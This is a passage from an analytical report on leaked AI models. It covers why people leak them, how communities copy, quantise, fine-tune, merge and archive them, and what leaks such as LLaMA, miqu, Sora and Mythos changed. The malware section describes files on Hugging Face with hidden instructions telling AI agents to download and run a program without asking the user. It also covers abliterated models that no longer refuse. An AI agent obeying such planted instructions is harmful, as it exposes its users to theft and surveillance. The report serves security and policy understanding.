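Even if every DDoS attack in ENISA's latest figures was ideological, another 6 per cent of all incidents, or about 500, were ideological attacks of some other kind. That is about 12 per cent of the non-DDoS incidents, well above Verizon's 2 or 3 per cent, and the share would be higher if some DDoS attackers wanted money. One likely reason for the gap is that ENISA collected its data mainly from open sources, and activists tend to announce their attacks. The table of AI leaks has the same bias.

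The mix of motives also varies with the victim. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* covers activity against EU institutions and the organisations around them. It attributes 38 per cent to espionage and prepositioning (gaining access to a system for later use) and 30 per cent to cybercrime. If those categories don't overlap, ideology can account for at most 32 per cent. Foreign governments have obvious reasons to spy on EU institutions and may have similar reasons to spy on a leading AI laboratory, so the average for all companies may be a poor guide to the risks such a laboratory faces.

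Verizon's figures for insider misuse are the most relevant to employees. Convenience was the leading motive, at 60 per cent, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Grudges accounted for 4 per cent and fun for 2 per cent. Verizon did not list ideology, although the 2 per cent of cases it labelled "Other" could include a few. These figures suggest that employees rarely take data on principle, but most of these employees had nothing comparable to an AI model to release. A hospital clerk who believes strongly in openness, for example, is unlikely to publish patients' records for that reason.

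None of these reports measures AI leaks directly. Of the seven leaks in the table, only Sora falls within the twelve months Verizon covers. Suno learned of its breach just after that period ended. Sora might not meet Verizon's definition of a breach, because visitors to the artists' page received new videos, not OpenAI's data. Verizon's count could therefore exclude the one AI leak with a clearly documented ideological motive.

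The general figures still help show how much to read into the Sora case. If AI leaks were like other breaches in the information sector, and only 2 per cent were ideological, a group of seven would include at least one ideological case about 13 per cent of the time. The Sora protest alone is therefore weak evidence that AI attracts unusually many ideological leakers. Three ideological cases would be much stronger evidence, but the motive in two of the three is inferred.

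Curiosity may deserve more attention than it gets. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that less capable attackers usually want money or act "for the lols", and he called the second motive surprisingly common. The Suno hacker and the Discord group both fit the second motive. Among the motives that leakers or their associates have stated, curiosity accounts for two cases and ideology for one.

### Whether the motive is growing or fading

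All four leaks of weights in the table happened by January 2024, and the later cases involved access or code. If each weight leak had been equally likely to fall in any month from January 2022 to November 2026, the chance of all four falling in the first 25 months would be about 3 per cent. That suggests a real decline, although someone looking for a striking gap in a short list of dates can often find one.

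Leaks of weights could decline even if just as many people believed in openness. Firms may have become more careful about sending out files, and Meta replaced its gated release with much more permissive terms, which left less to leak. No one has confirmed an ideological motive in any of the four cases, so their dates are weak evidence about whether that motive is fading.

The open-access motive may be getting less common, because someone who wants to run a capable model at home now has many to choose from. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, telling a conference in November 2026 that open-weight models were "getting almost as good as frontier models". Kurtz was warning about models without safeguards, and he has an interest in making them sound formidable because his company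 sells protection against attacks. But even if the remaining gap is larger than he implied, a leaker has less to offer the public than in early 2023, when LLaMA had few downloadable rivals.

People can also support open AI without taking anything from a firm. Pirate Face, a website styled after file-sharing sites, offers torrents of models that their developers have already published and promises that no one can ever take them down. Volunteers there can resist possible future censorship without breaking a promise to an employer or facing a trade-secret lawsuit. Projects like this probably attract some people who would otherwise be tempted to leak, but they may also lead others to see any restriction on a model as illegitimate.

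The growth of restricted models gives people who want AI open more reason to leak. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, they could not obtain it lawfully, and open-weight developers may not have matched it. Such a model is a more tempting target than one with many similar free alternatives. But Mythos was the first prominent test of whether restriction provokes ideological leaks, and it seems to have attracted curiosity instead.

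Anger at AI firms could produce more leaks too, but not necessarily leaks of weights. Many critics object that the firms trained models on other people's work without permission. Someone with that objection has good reason to publish evidence of the training data, as the Suno hacker did, whatever the motive, or to embarrass the firm by briefly opening up its service. Publishing the weights would only add to the harm, as with NovelAI. If resentment of the firms grows, the next protest is more likely to open up access to a service, as in the Sora leak, than to release weights, as in the LLaMA leak.

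Government policy could change how common this motive is more quickly than technology or public opinion could. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights were trying to prevent new American restrictions. If the US government imposed them, some models that developers now publish would stay private, and the employees who had expected to publish them would already have access to the files.

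## How communities copy, adapt and preserve a leaked model

A leaker only has to release a model once, and other people then keep it in circulation. They copy the file, check that it is genuine, shrink it to fit ordinary computers, write software that supports it and make new models from it. When websites remove it, some people upload it again under another name, and others store a copy in case it disappears. The order varies. Whoever posted miqu, for instance, had shrunk it before posting it.

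### Copies and hashes

The LLaMA torrent of March 2023 contained the 7-billion and 65-billion versions, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023). The larger one alone takes up about 130 gigabytes. BitTorrent software splits files into pieces, often of about 16 megabytes, which would make roughly 7,750 pieces for the larger version. A downloader can collect them from many strangers in any order and starts sharing them long before the download finishes. A torrent therefore tends to speed up when thousands of people want the same file, while an ordinary website slows down. It also keeps working after the original uploader leaves, as long as the remaining users hold every piece between them.

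Hashes let downloaders check that strangers have sent them the right pieces. A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different hash. There are about 10^77 possible values, so two different files will practically never match by chance. A torrent includes the hashes of its pieces, and the software discards any piece that doesn't match.

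A matching hash proves only that two files are identical, so somebody still has to vouch for one of them. This is easy with a lawfully published model. Each file in *OpenModelDB mirror for the rupscale web demo*, a set of copied image models, was checked against the hash in a public catalogue before being uploaded. The developer of a leaked model usually hasn't published a hash. Di Ferrante could authenticate LLaMA by comparing it with the version Meta had distributed. Miqu's first users had nothing to compare it with and had to guess its origin from its answers until Mensch confirmed it.

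A torrent can still become unavailable if everyone stops sharing it. The formula for the chance of at least one leak also gives the chance that at least one holder will still be sharing the file in a year. If each holder independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the file has a 10 per cent chance of remaining available with one holder, 65 per cent with ten and 99.5 per cent with fifty. Large numbers therefore help a loosely committed crowd keep a file available, just as they make it harder for a firm to keep one private.

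### Fitting the model into memory

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer normally has to hold all of its weights in memory. A byte is eight bits, so the memory needed is

number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

At the usual 16 bits, LLaMA's 65 billion weights take 130 gigabytes. Quantised to 4 bits, they take 32.5.

| LLaMA version | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
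| 13 billion weights | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 65 billion weights | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A simple method is to divide the weights into small groups, choose a step size for each group and round each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. If the step is 0.1, the available values might run from −0.8 to 0.7, and a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. The file also has to record the step sizes. If every 32 weights share one 16-bit step, this adds half a bit per weight, and the largest LLaMA grows from 32.5 to about 36.6 gigabytes. The computer also needs memory for the text it is processing.

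Rounding makes a model slightly worse, and nobody can undo it from the rounded file alone. After miqu appeared, people expanded it back to 16 bits per weight so that ordinary training tools could use it. This made the file bigger but didn't restore the lost precision, because a weight that was rounded to 0.3 is still 0.3 when stored in 16 bits.

Quantisation mattered so much for LLaMA because Meta's own software needed Nvidia hardware. In March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program meant mainly to run LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook. He wrote that he had put it together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly". It worked, and Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter version on his laptop one night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. He credits Gerganov with making LLaMA usable on a much wider range of hardware and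 starting the movement of people who run language models at home.

Before llama.cpp, most people who downloaded the torrent needed to own or rent a suitable Nvidia card to do much with it. With llama.cpp, an ordinary laptop could run the smaller versions. Shrinking a file also makes it easier to pass on. Over a 100-megabit home connection, the 65-billion-parameter version takes nearly three hours to download at 16 bits and about 43 minutes at 4 bits.

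### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111

Software support for leaked files had already caused a dispute after the NovelAI breach. A programmer known as AUTOMATIC1111 ran the most popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, the public model NovelAI had built on. Within days of the leak, the programmer added support for features in NovelAI's files, notably hypernetworks, which are small add-on networks that alter an image model's style. Stability AI banned AUTOMATIC1111 from its Stable Diffusion Discord server over allegedly stolen code. AUTOMATIC1111 denied stealing any, and defenders argued that the disputed lines resembled code that was already public. Some users reported finding lines in NovelAI's leaked code that seemed to come from AUTOMATIC1111's project.

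The argument mixed up two complaints. If AUTOMATIC1111 had pasted in NovelAI's code, that would have been copying, whatever the purpose. Writing original software that can open a leaked file is different, since the software contains none of the firm's work and may have many lawful users. Hypernetworks, for example, also work with models that nobody leaked. But the support made the stolen files more useful, and its timing strongly suggested a connection to the leak.

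Gerganov didn't face the same accusation, although llama.cpp probably did far more to spread LLaMA. One reason may be that Meta had given LLaMA to researchers who could lawfully use his program, whereas Anlatan hadn't given its weights to anyone.

### Fine-tuning the leaked model

Once hobbyists can run a model on their own computers, they start to change it. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which takes much more memory than running it. A method called LoRA needs less memory. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, a typical table of weights is 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA represents the correction as the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original table.

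The best-known early model built on LLaMA was Alpaca, the instruction-following model whose weights Stanford withheld while it talked to Meta. For less than $600, the Stanford team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples it had generated with an OpenAI model. Hobbyists soon reproduced the result with LoRA. Stanford presumably used an approved copy of LLaMA, since its laboratory was the kind of applicant Meta had in mind, although people often include Alpaca among the products of the leak. The leak let many more people apply Stanford's method to LLaMA.

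Developers also found ways to share models built from LLaMA without sharing LLaMA itself. The team behind Vicuna, a chatbot released the same spring, published only the difference between its weights and Meta's. If an original weight is 0.50 and fine-tuning changes it to 0.53, the published file contains 0.03, which is useless without the original weight. This respected Meta's licence, but the team had no way to tell whether people were adding the difference to an approved copy of LLaMA or to one from 4chan.

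### Merges and uncertain ancestry

A merge needs no training at all. The simplest kind is a weighted average of two models with the same structure. If A and B are the values of the same weight in the two models, the merged weight is

αA + (1 − α)B,

where α is the share given to the first model. With α at 0.7, weights of 0.20 and 0.40 become 0.26. A program repeats this for every weight, which a home computer can do in minutes. It usually works only if the models descend from a common ancestor, because otherwise the weights in the same position do unrelated jobs. Hobbyists' image models mostly did have a common ancestor, Stable Diffusion, and so did NovelAI's.

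The best-known model thought to descend from NovelAI's is Anything V3, an anime image generator that appeared in late 2022. Its maker didn't document how it was made, but many users believe it is a merge or a further-trained version of the leaked model, because it has a similar style and needs similar settings. Users who compared hashes also reported that its decoder, which turns the model's internal representation into a picture, was identical to NovelAI's.

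If they were right about the hash, somebody copied the decoder. This is weaker evidence that the rest of the model was copied, because people often swap decoders between image models. The model still most likely descends from the leaked weights, but only a comparison of the main networks or an account from the maker would settle it.

Later merges are harder to trace. If someone mixes NovelAI's model half and half with an unrelated descendant of Stable Diffusion, and each person after that does the same with the result, NovelAI's share falls to 50 per cent, then 25, and about 3 after five merges. People also tend to merge popular models, so someone who has never looked for the leaked file can easily use a model that contains part of it. Some makers published their recipes, but a recipe that lists Anything V3 helps trace the leaked model only if people know what Anything V3 contains.

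The table sets out how certain the ancestry of these models is.

| Descendant | Parent | Evidence for the parent | Made from a leaked copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything V3 | NovelAI's image model | Users' comparisons, no account from its maker | Probably |
| Alpaca | LLaMA, 7 billion | Its developers' own description | Probably not |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | Its developers' own description | Not established |
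| miqu-1-103b | miqu | Its maker's own description | Yes |

When a merge is anonymous, the original firm must choose between pursuing a popular model on incomplete evidence and leaving alone one that probably contains its work. A new name is weak evidence that someone is hiding the model's origin, because any merged model needs a name.

### Claude Code, a spread without a leaker

A file can go through most of these stages even if nobody meant to release it. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a routine update to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and accidentally included a source map, which matches a compressed program with its readable source. The map exposed about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. A software engineer noticed, and a post on X that claimed to link to the code received more than 30 million views, according to Business Standard's *Claude Code leak* (2026). Anthropic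 blamed "human error, not a security breach" and said somebody had missed a manual step.

Anthropic had put the code in a public release itself, so no insider leaked it and no intruder stole it. The model was not exposed, because Claude Code runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to Claude, whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. People mostly read the code for hints about how the tool worked and what was coming next, and they found an unreleased assistant called Kairos that would stay active in the background. The security firm Tanium warned that attackers could also learn from the code, for instance about how the tool handles local files.

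Anthropic asked GitHub to remove a project that contained the exposed code, along with about 100 of its forks, which are linked copies made by other users. GitHub's records show that it applied the request to about 8,100 projects. The French article *Anthropic affirme que son avis DMCA visant à lutter contre la diffusion* reports a company spokesperson's explanation that the project belonged to the same network of forks as Anthropic's official Claude Code page. The request therefore also affected developers who had lawfully copied what Anthropic published there. Anthropic apologetically called this an accident and cut the request back to one project and 96 forks, but by then it had angered many people who had never shared the exposed code.

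The same error occurred in November 2026 in a case that didn't involve Anthropic. A notice covered four files in a tool for unlocking paid features in a gaming app, but GitHub again applied it to the whole network, affecting more than 100,000 projects. Van der Sar reports in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that the original project stayed online without the four files.

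The notices didn't stop the Claude Code leak from spreading either. Copies remained on GitHub, and others appeared on Codeberg, a similar site based in Germany. Within hours of the leak, a developer had also used an AI tool to translate the whole program into the programming language Python. *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright* (Freire, 2026) reports that the translation, called claw-code, received 100,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes) in a day and was still available two weeks later.

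Such a rewrite can preserve what a program does while sharing hardly a line with the original, so neither a hash nor a text search will find it. It may still infringe copyright. Nobody can rewrite a model's weights this way, because neither a person nor an AI tool can read billions of numbers and restate them. The nearest equivalent is distillation, which takes a good deal of computing. Leaked code may therefore be easier than leaked weights to make unrecognisable to the firm, although the rewritten program still needs a model to work.

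### The archives of 2026

By late 2026 volunteers were building archives for AI models, mostly out of fear that published models would disappear. Most open-weight models are on Hugging Face. Its users downloaded models 2.2 billion times between June 2020 and August 2025, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. In 2026 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to all developers, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

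Some users weren't reassured. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* describes a blogger's warning that November to save models "while you still can". Delangue replied, "We're not going anywhere!" Others on Reddit pointed out that Nvidia benefits from open models because people buy its chips to run them. That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but individual models do disappear. Hugging Face had removed a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, though there was no evidence that Nvidia was involved. A user in a thread on Nvidia's forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, complained that Microsoft had withdrawn two of its models, including VibeVoice.

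Volunteers had begun making backups well before this. A programmer started LlamaTor, a project for sharing models by torrent, in September 2023, but it had only 60 stars by June 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. A Hugging Face account named backups keeps copies of models, including parts of VibeVoice, and asks Hugging Face not to delete it. Those copies protect against a developer withdrawing its model, but they would be lost if Hugging Face closed.

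The newer archives use torrents to avoid depending on one host. Pirate Face draws on more than 669,000 models whose licences permit copying, and attaches Hugging Face's hashes so that users can check their downloads. It advertises torrents that "live forever", but its front page listed only one to nine people sharing each of its trending models. The 765-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had only one. Such a model currently remains available mainly because Hugging Face still hosts it, and Pirate Face lets users download from there too.

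LibreAGI is a private site that people join by application or invitation. Members earn credits for sharing models, and to encourage them to share scarce ones, the site gives four times the basic rate for a model with only one remaining copy. Alvy (2026), in *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial*, compares the site to Noah's ark and thinks such archives are valuable to historians as well as developers.

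Park (2026), in *LibreAGI*, checked all 33 models in that site's public catalogue and found that every listed file matched the original on Hugging Face. The catalogue also contains the part of each torrent that software uses to calculate the torrent's identifying hash. This part doesn't include the address of LibreAGI's server, so if the site closed, someone else could run a new server, and members who still had the files could find one another under the same identifiers.

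LibreAGI says its purpose is to protect the models most likely to disappear. Park found that all 30 Hugging Face pages that the catalogue's models came from were still online and open to everyone. Thirty of the 33 models belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family, and 23 were abliterated versions, which no longer refuse requests. The collection seems to reflect what members enjoy using at least as much as which models are at risk, though members may reasonably think that hosts will remove abliterated models first.

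A third project, llama.garden, lets visitors report that nobody is sharing a torrent. Before a visitor can submit a report, their computer has to work on a puzzle for about ten seconds, so flooding the site with false reports would take a lot of computing time. The site publishes each report through Nostr, a network of independent servers, so others can see which models need people to share them.

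All three deal mainly in models that developers have lawfully published. LibreAGI accepts a model only if it matches a public page on Hugging Face and has one of three approved licences, although Park found four entries whose licence labels didn't fit the original terms. A file like miqu's should fail that test. But the technology would work equally well for leaked models, and volunteers who use it for lawful ones gain the software, habits and spare disks that would help preserve a leaked one.

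### Malware in "uncensored" models

People who download models from strangers also risk downloading malware. In November 2026 a security researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public collections of files on Hugging Face and found five that contained malware or hidden instructions to fetch it, according to the Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Users had downloaded them 2,428 times. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* (黃, 2026) reported that the count reached 2,807 before Hugging Face removed them all on 29 November.

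Two of the five offered "uncensored" or abliterated language models. The attacker had attached a Windows program to the end of each model file, in a part that the software for running models does not read, so the models worked normally. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the first upload to 14 November. Twelve days later the attacker changed the models' standing instructions so that every answer began with a command. The hidden program started only if the user ran that command. It could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

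The other three files targeted AI agents, programs that use a model to operate a computer. Hidden instructions in the files told the agent to download and run something from the internet, which it might do without asking its user. HeadTopics describes all five models as uncensored, but 黃 identifies these three as programming models. That fits the files' purpose better, because programmers often let agents run commands.

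A hash would have given limited protection, because confirming that a file is the one its publisher released helps only if the publisher is honest. Anyone who recorded the hashes on 14 November would have noticed that the file changed on the 26th. But the hidden program was there from the start, so a perfect copy of the first version was already infected.

Five files out of more than three million is a tiny share, and downloading one doesn't necessarily infect a computer. But other methods are more common. In May 2026 someone copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model and added a program that stole data from people who ran it. The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, many of them probably faked, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). One of six related uploads was presented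 as an uncensored model. Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face's library, has flagged about 51,700 of more than four million models, The Next Web (2026) reported. That is about 1.3 per cent, including files that were only suspicious.

None of these reports describes malware in a leaked model, but people who look for leaked models take similar risks without an official page to compare the file against. NovelAI's image models leaked in a format that can run a program as soon as someone opens the file, and users had only one another's word that it was safe. The user on Nvidia's forum advised others to download models only as safetensors, a newer format that can't do this. Safetensors still doesn't protect against altered instructions stored beside the weights.

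### Why people share what someone else leaked

Most sharers seem to want the model for themselves, as the users of novelai.dev did. People adopted llama.cpp because it let them run a chatbot on a laptop. Keeping a download available afterwards requires very little of them and breaks no promise to the firm.

Some sharers also want recognition. Whoever posts a popular version first earns stars, downloads and acknowledgment in other people's merges. LibreAGI explicitly rewards members with credits, so outsiders can't tell whether a member who keeps a rare model available cares about the model or the credits. Presser was proud of his copy of LLaMA and also sincerely believed in access.

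Defiance is clearest when people restore something that a host has removed. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They called this archiving. People had used such models to make sexual images without the subjects' consent. Those subjects had a far stronger claim to have the files deleted than anyone had to keep them, and saving everything on principle in effect disregards their objection.

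Each sharer can also say that one more copy makes no difference, and once a file is popular this is nearly true. If fifty people each have an independent 10 per cent chance of still sharing it in a year, the fiftieth raises the chance that anyone is still sharing it by about 0.06 percentage points. The first person to post it can't use that excuse. Thousands of people who would never have taken a model from its owner will pass on a copy that already seems impossible to stop, which is one reason why a sharer's motives are poor evidence of the leaker's.

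Preservation could become a motive for leaking as well as for sharing. vale.rocks' *AI Model History Is Being Lost* laments that OpenAI and Anthropic keep retiring models that people can use only through the firms' servers. Volunteers who archive open-weight models can't preserve these because they never had the files. Someone inside a firm might copy an old model to save it, even if they don't believe the firm should publish its current ones. No known leaker has given that reason, and a firm could largely remove the motive by depositing its retired weights with an archive that keeps them sealed.

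## What difference a leaked model makes

Volunteers can keep a leaked model available for years, but most people lose interest once they can lawfully get one as good. The effect of a leak is what it lets people do that they can't do with public models, and for how long. This depends on how far the leaked model is ahead of public ones, how soon an open-weight model catches up, and how many people can run the leaked model.

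If a firm already sells access to a model, a leaked copy gives ordinary customers lower costs, more privacy and the freedom to modify it, but few new abilities. Someone whose requests the firm would block gains more, because the firm can't monitor how the copy is used. Without the leak, that person would probably use the best open-weight model. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version, meaning one altered so that it no longer refuses requests, so the leak adds only what the leaked model can do better than those versions.

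A leaked model makes a difference until the people who have it can get an equally capable one elsewhere, even if its owner has already built something better. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that if a stolen model could help someone do something terrible, he would not care that the company had a more capable one a few months later. Some consequences also outlast the advantage the model gives. For example, an attacker could use a leaked model to find software flaws in March and exploit them in December.

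The benefits of a leak add up across its users, so a model that few people can run does the public little good. A single user may be enough to cause severe harm, though. Suppose one user in a million would use the model to cause such harm. The chance that at least one does is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 users and about 10 per cent with 100,000. Anything that keeps people from running the model therefore reduces the risk, unless it mainly stops harmless users.

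### How far behind open models are

To measure the lag, researchers usually take an open-weight model's score and look for the first closed model that reached it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a similar index from another company. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry gives a newer estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

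| What the tests measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Average of the leaders | 4 months |
| General ability, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Separate cyber skills, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, mid-2026 (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber ability, October 2026 (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

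AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Barry's higher figure doesn't mean the gap widened again, because he used different tests. The choice of test can greatly change the measured gap. Raschka put Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days behind closed models when it came out in 2024, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that it only matched GPT-4, then more than a year old, on a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

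If the newest closed model leaks, people need to know when open models will reach its level. Even a reliable lag doesn't directly show this, because it measures how long ago closed models passed the level that open ones have now reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had already scored 60. Raschka's figures imply that an open model passed Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, about five months after Fable 5 reached the public. If someone had leaked Fable 5 at launch, it could have stayed ahead of open models for up to five months, rather than 3.4.

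An unreleased model could stay ahead even longer. Raschka counted only models the public could use, and noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a firm tests a model internally for three months before launch, an employee who leaks it at the start of testing adds those three months to the model's lead.

Averages also combine abilities that spread at different speeds. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and its American counterpart, tested it on 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never built an attack that could run any code the attacker chose, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. This is a good comparison for a leak because the testers had switched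 off the closed models' outer safeguards, which a thief who took only the weights would leave behind.

The average lag between closed and open models is least helpful for a model like Mythos. AISI described Mythos as one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and warned that its estimate of the lag could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. In August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Chinese firm Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that both models were strong at building complete attacks without human help. They did not claim that the two models were equal.

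Independent tests suggest that open models have caught up on some attacks but not the hardest. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had the open model GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It worked out the flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, at a computing cost of about $1,000 each. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent of the tasks in simulated company networks, against 81 per cent for a model that OpenAI gives only to trusted partners. But in *php2shell*, a small test by the security company Hacktron, two closed models adapted a known attack to a new server, while three open ones, including GLM-5.3, failed.

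A leak of Mythos's weights in April would therefore have given attackers perhaps four months' use of an ability they could not otherwise get, and longer for the hardest attacks. Defenders would also have lost their head start. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software first, and these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws, according to Fasano and colleagues. For ordinary work, a leak would add less than it did in 2023. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

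### Who could run a very large model

Hobbyists could run LLaMA and miqu at home. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights needs

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes,

or about 1.4 terabytes, for the weights alone. That would fill 44 home graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each, or 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. AI companies, cloud providers, governments and some universities have such equipment. A determined hobbyist could keep most of the model on disk, but might wait a very long time for each answer.

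But size alone doesn't make a model dangerous. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), GLM-5.3 has a base of 700 billion weights. That is a quarter as many as in this example, and at 4 bits per weight the model would fit on five of the data-centre chips.

People who can't afford to buy the chips can also rent them. If a data-centre chip costs $3 an hour, the 18 needed to run the largest model cost $54 an hour, so someone with $1,000 could run it for about 18 hours. If the model was lawfully published, hosting companies set up the machines and charge for each request. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with a DeepSeek model, and about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison.

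A reputable host would not knowingly offer a leaked model, so people who wanted to use one would have to rent servers and install it themselves. That takes skill, and the cloud company might notice. But criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to run AI models, and one group with enough machines could sell access to many others. The hardware requirement is therefore a much bigger obstacle for hobbyists than for organised criminals or states, so a very large model leaked for the public's benefit would mostly go to organisations.

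Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less. If that pace continues, home users may never need the leaked file to get similar abilities.

### What the known leaks changed

By these measures, Mythos offered the largest new ability of the four best-known cases but reached the fewest people.

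| Leak | What it added to public models | How long that lasted | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | An unusually capable model for home computers | At most four and a half months, until Llama 2 | Anyone with a good laptop |
| miqu | A downloadable model close to one that Mistral sold | Probably under six months | Owners of powerful home computers |
| Sora | A video generator that went on sale 13 days later | Three hours | Visitors to one web page |
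| Mythos | A much stronger ability to build cyberattacks | Days or weeks in April 2026 | A handful of people |

The estimate for miqu assumes that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was better than miqu, because it roughly matched GPT-4 and miqu had trailed GPT-4. Smaller open models may have overtaken miqu sooner.

There is more evidence of benefit from the LLaMA leak than from the others. Gerganov wrote llama.cpp within a week of the leak, and people have since used it to run many other models. But approved researchers also had LLaMA, and nobody appears to have measured how much of the later work depended on the leaked copy. Gerganov might also have written a similar program for the next good open model a few months later, in which case the leak mainly led him to write it sooner.

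There is even less evidence of harm. Ladish predicted a flood of personalised spam, but no well-known study has traced a measurable rise in spam or fraud to LLaMA. Mistral may have lost some customers because of Miqu, but it has published no figure. Other testers temporarily lost access to Sora because of the protest.

*Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) described the group's members as "allegedly without malicious intent" and reported no damage. The danger in the headline is a prediction about what criminals might do if they gained access the same way. The prediction may be correct, but the group's behaviour is not evidence for it.

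### Why people disagree about the harm

One interpretation of this record is that the fears were overstated. People warned about GPT-2 and then about LLaMA, and the disasters they predicted didn't happen. On this view, anyone who still predicts a disaster should explain why the outcome would be different this time.

Others reply that the leaked models were weak, or about to become public anyway, and that their harmlessness is weak evidence about a model with serious cyber or biological ability. Also, only four known leaks released weights. If each had a 53 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance (0.47^4) that none of the four did. The record therefore can't rule out quite a high risk, even if the next model is like the earlier ones.

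Harm from a leaked model is also harder to see than benefit. Developers publish what they build and name the model they used, but people can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. A lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that little occurred, though it is no reason to assume that a great deal of damage went unnoticed.

Many people expected mass attacks after researchers disclosed a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, but days later there was no convincing public evidence of any. Hacktron suggested explanations that have different implications for a leaked model. One is that crime is risky and stolen data is hard to turn into money. If so, attackers already have more ability than they use, and a leaked model would change little. Another is that attackers mostly have open models, which can't do the difficult part. In that case, leaking a leading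 closed model would remove one obstacle.

People also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from equal access. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument is strongest for a planned release, because defenders can prepare for it, whereas a leaker usually gives them no warning.

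The sceptics are probably right about LLaMA and miqu, but their critics are right that we can't generalise from those cases to a model like Mythos. That makes the record uninformative about such a leak, but it doesn't show that the leak would be disastrous.

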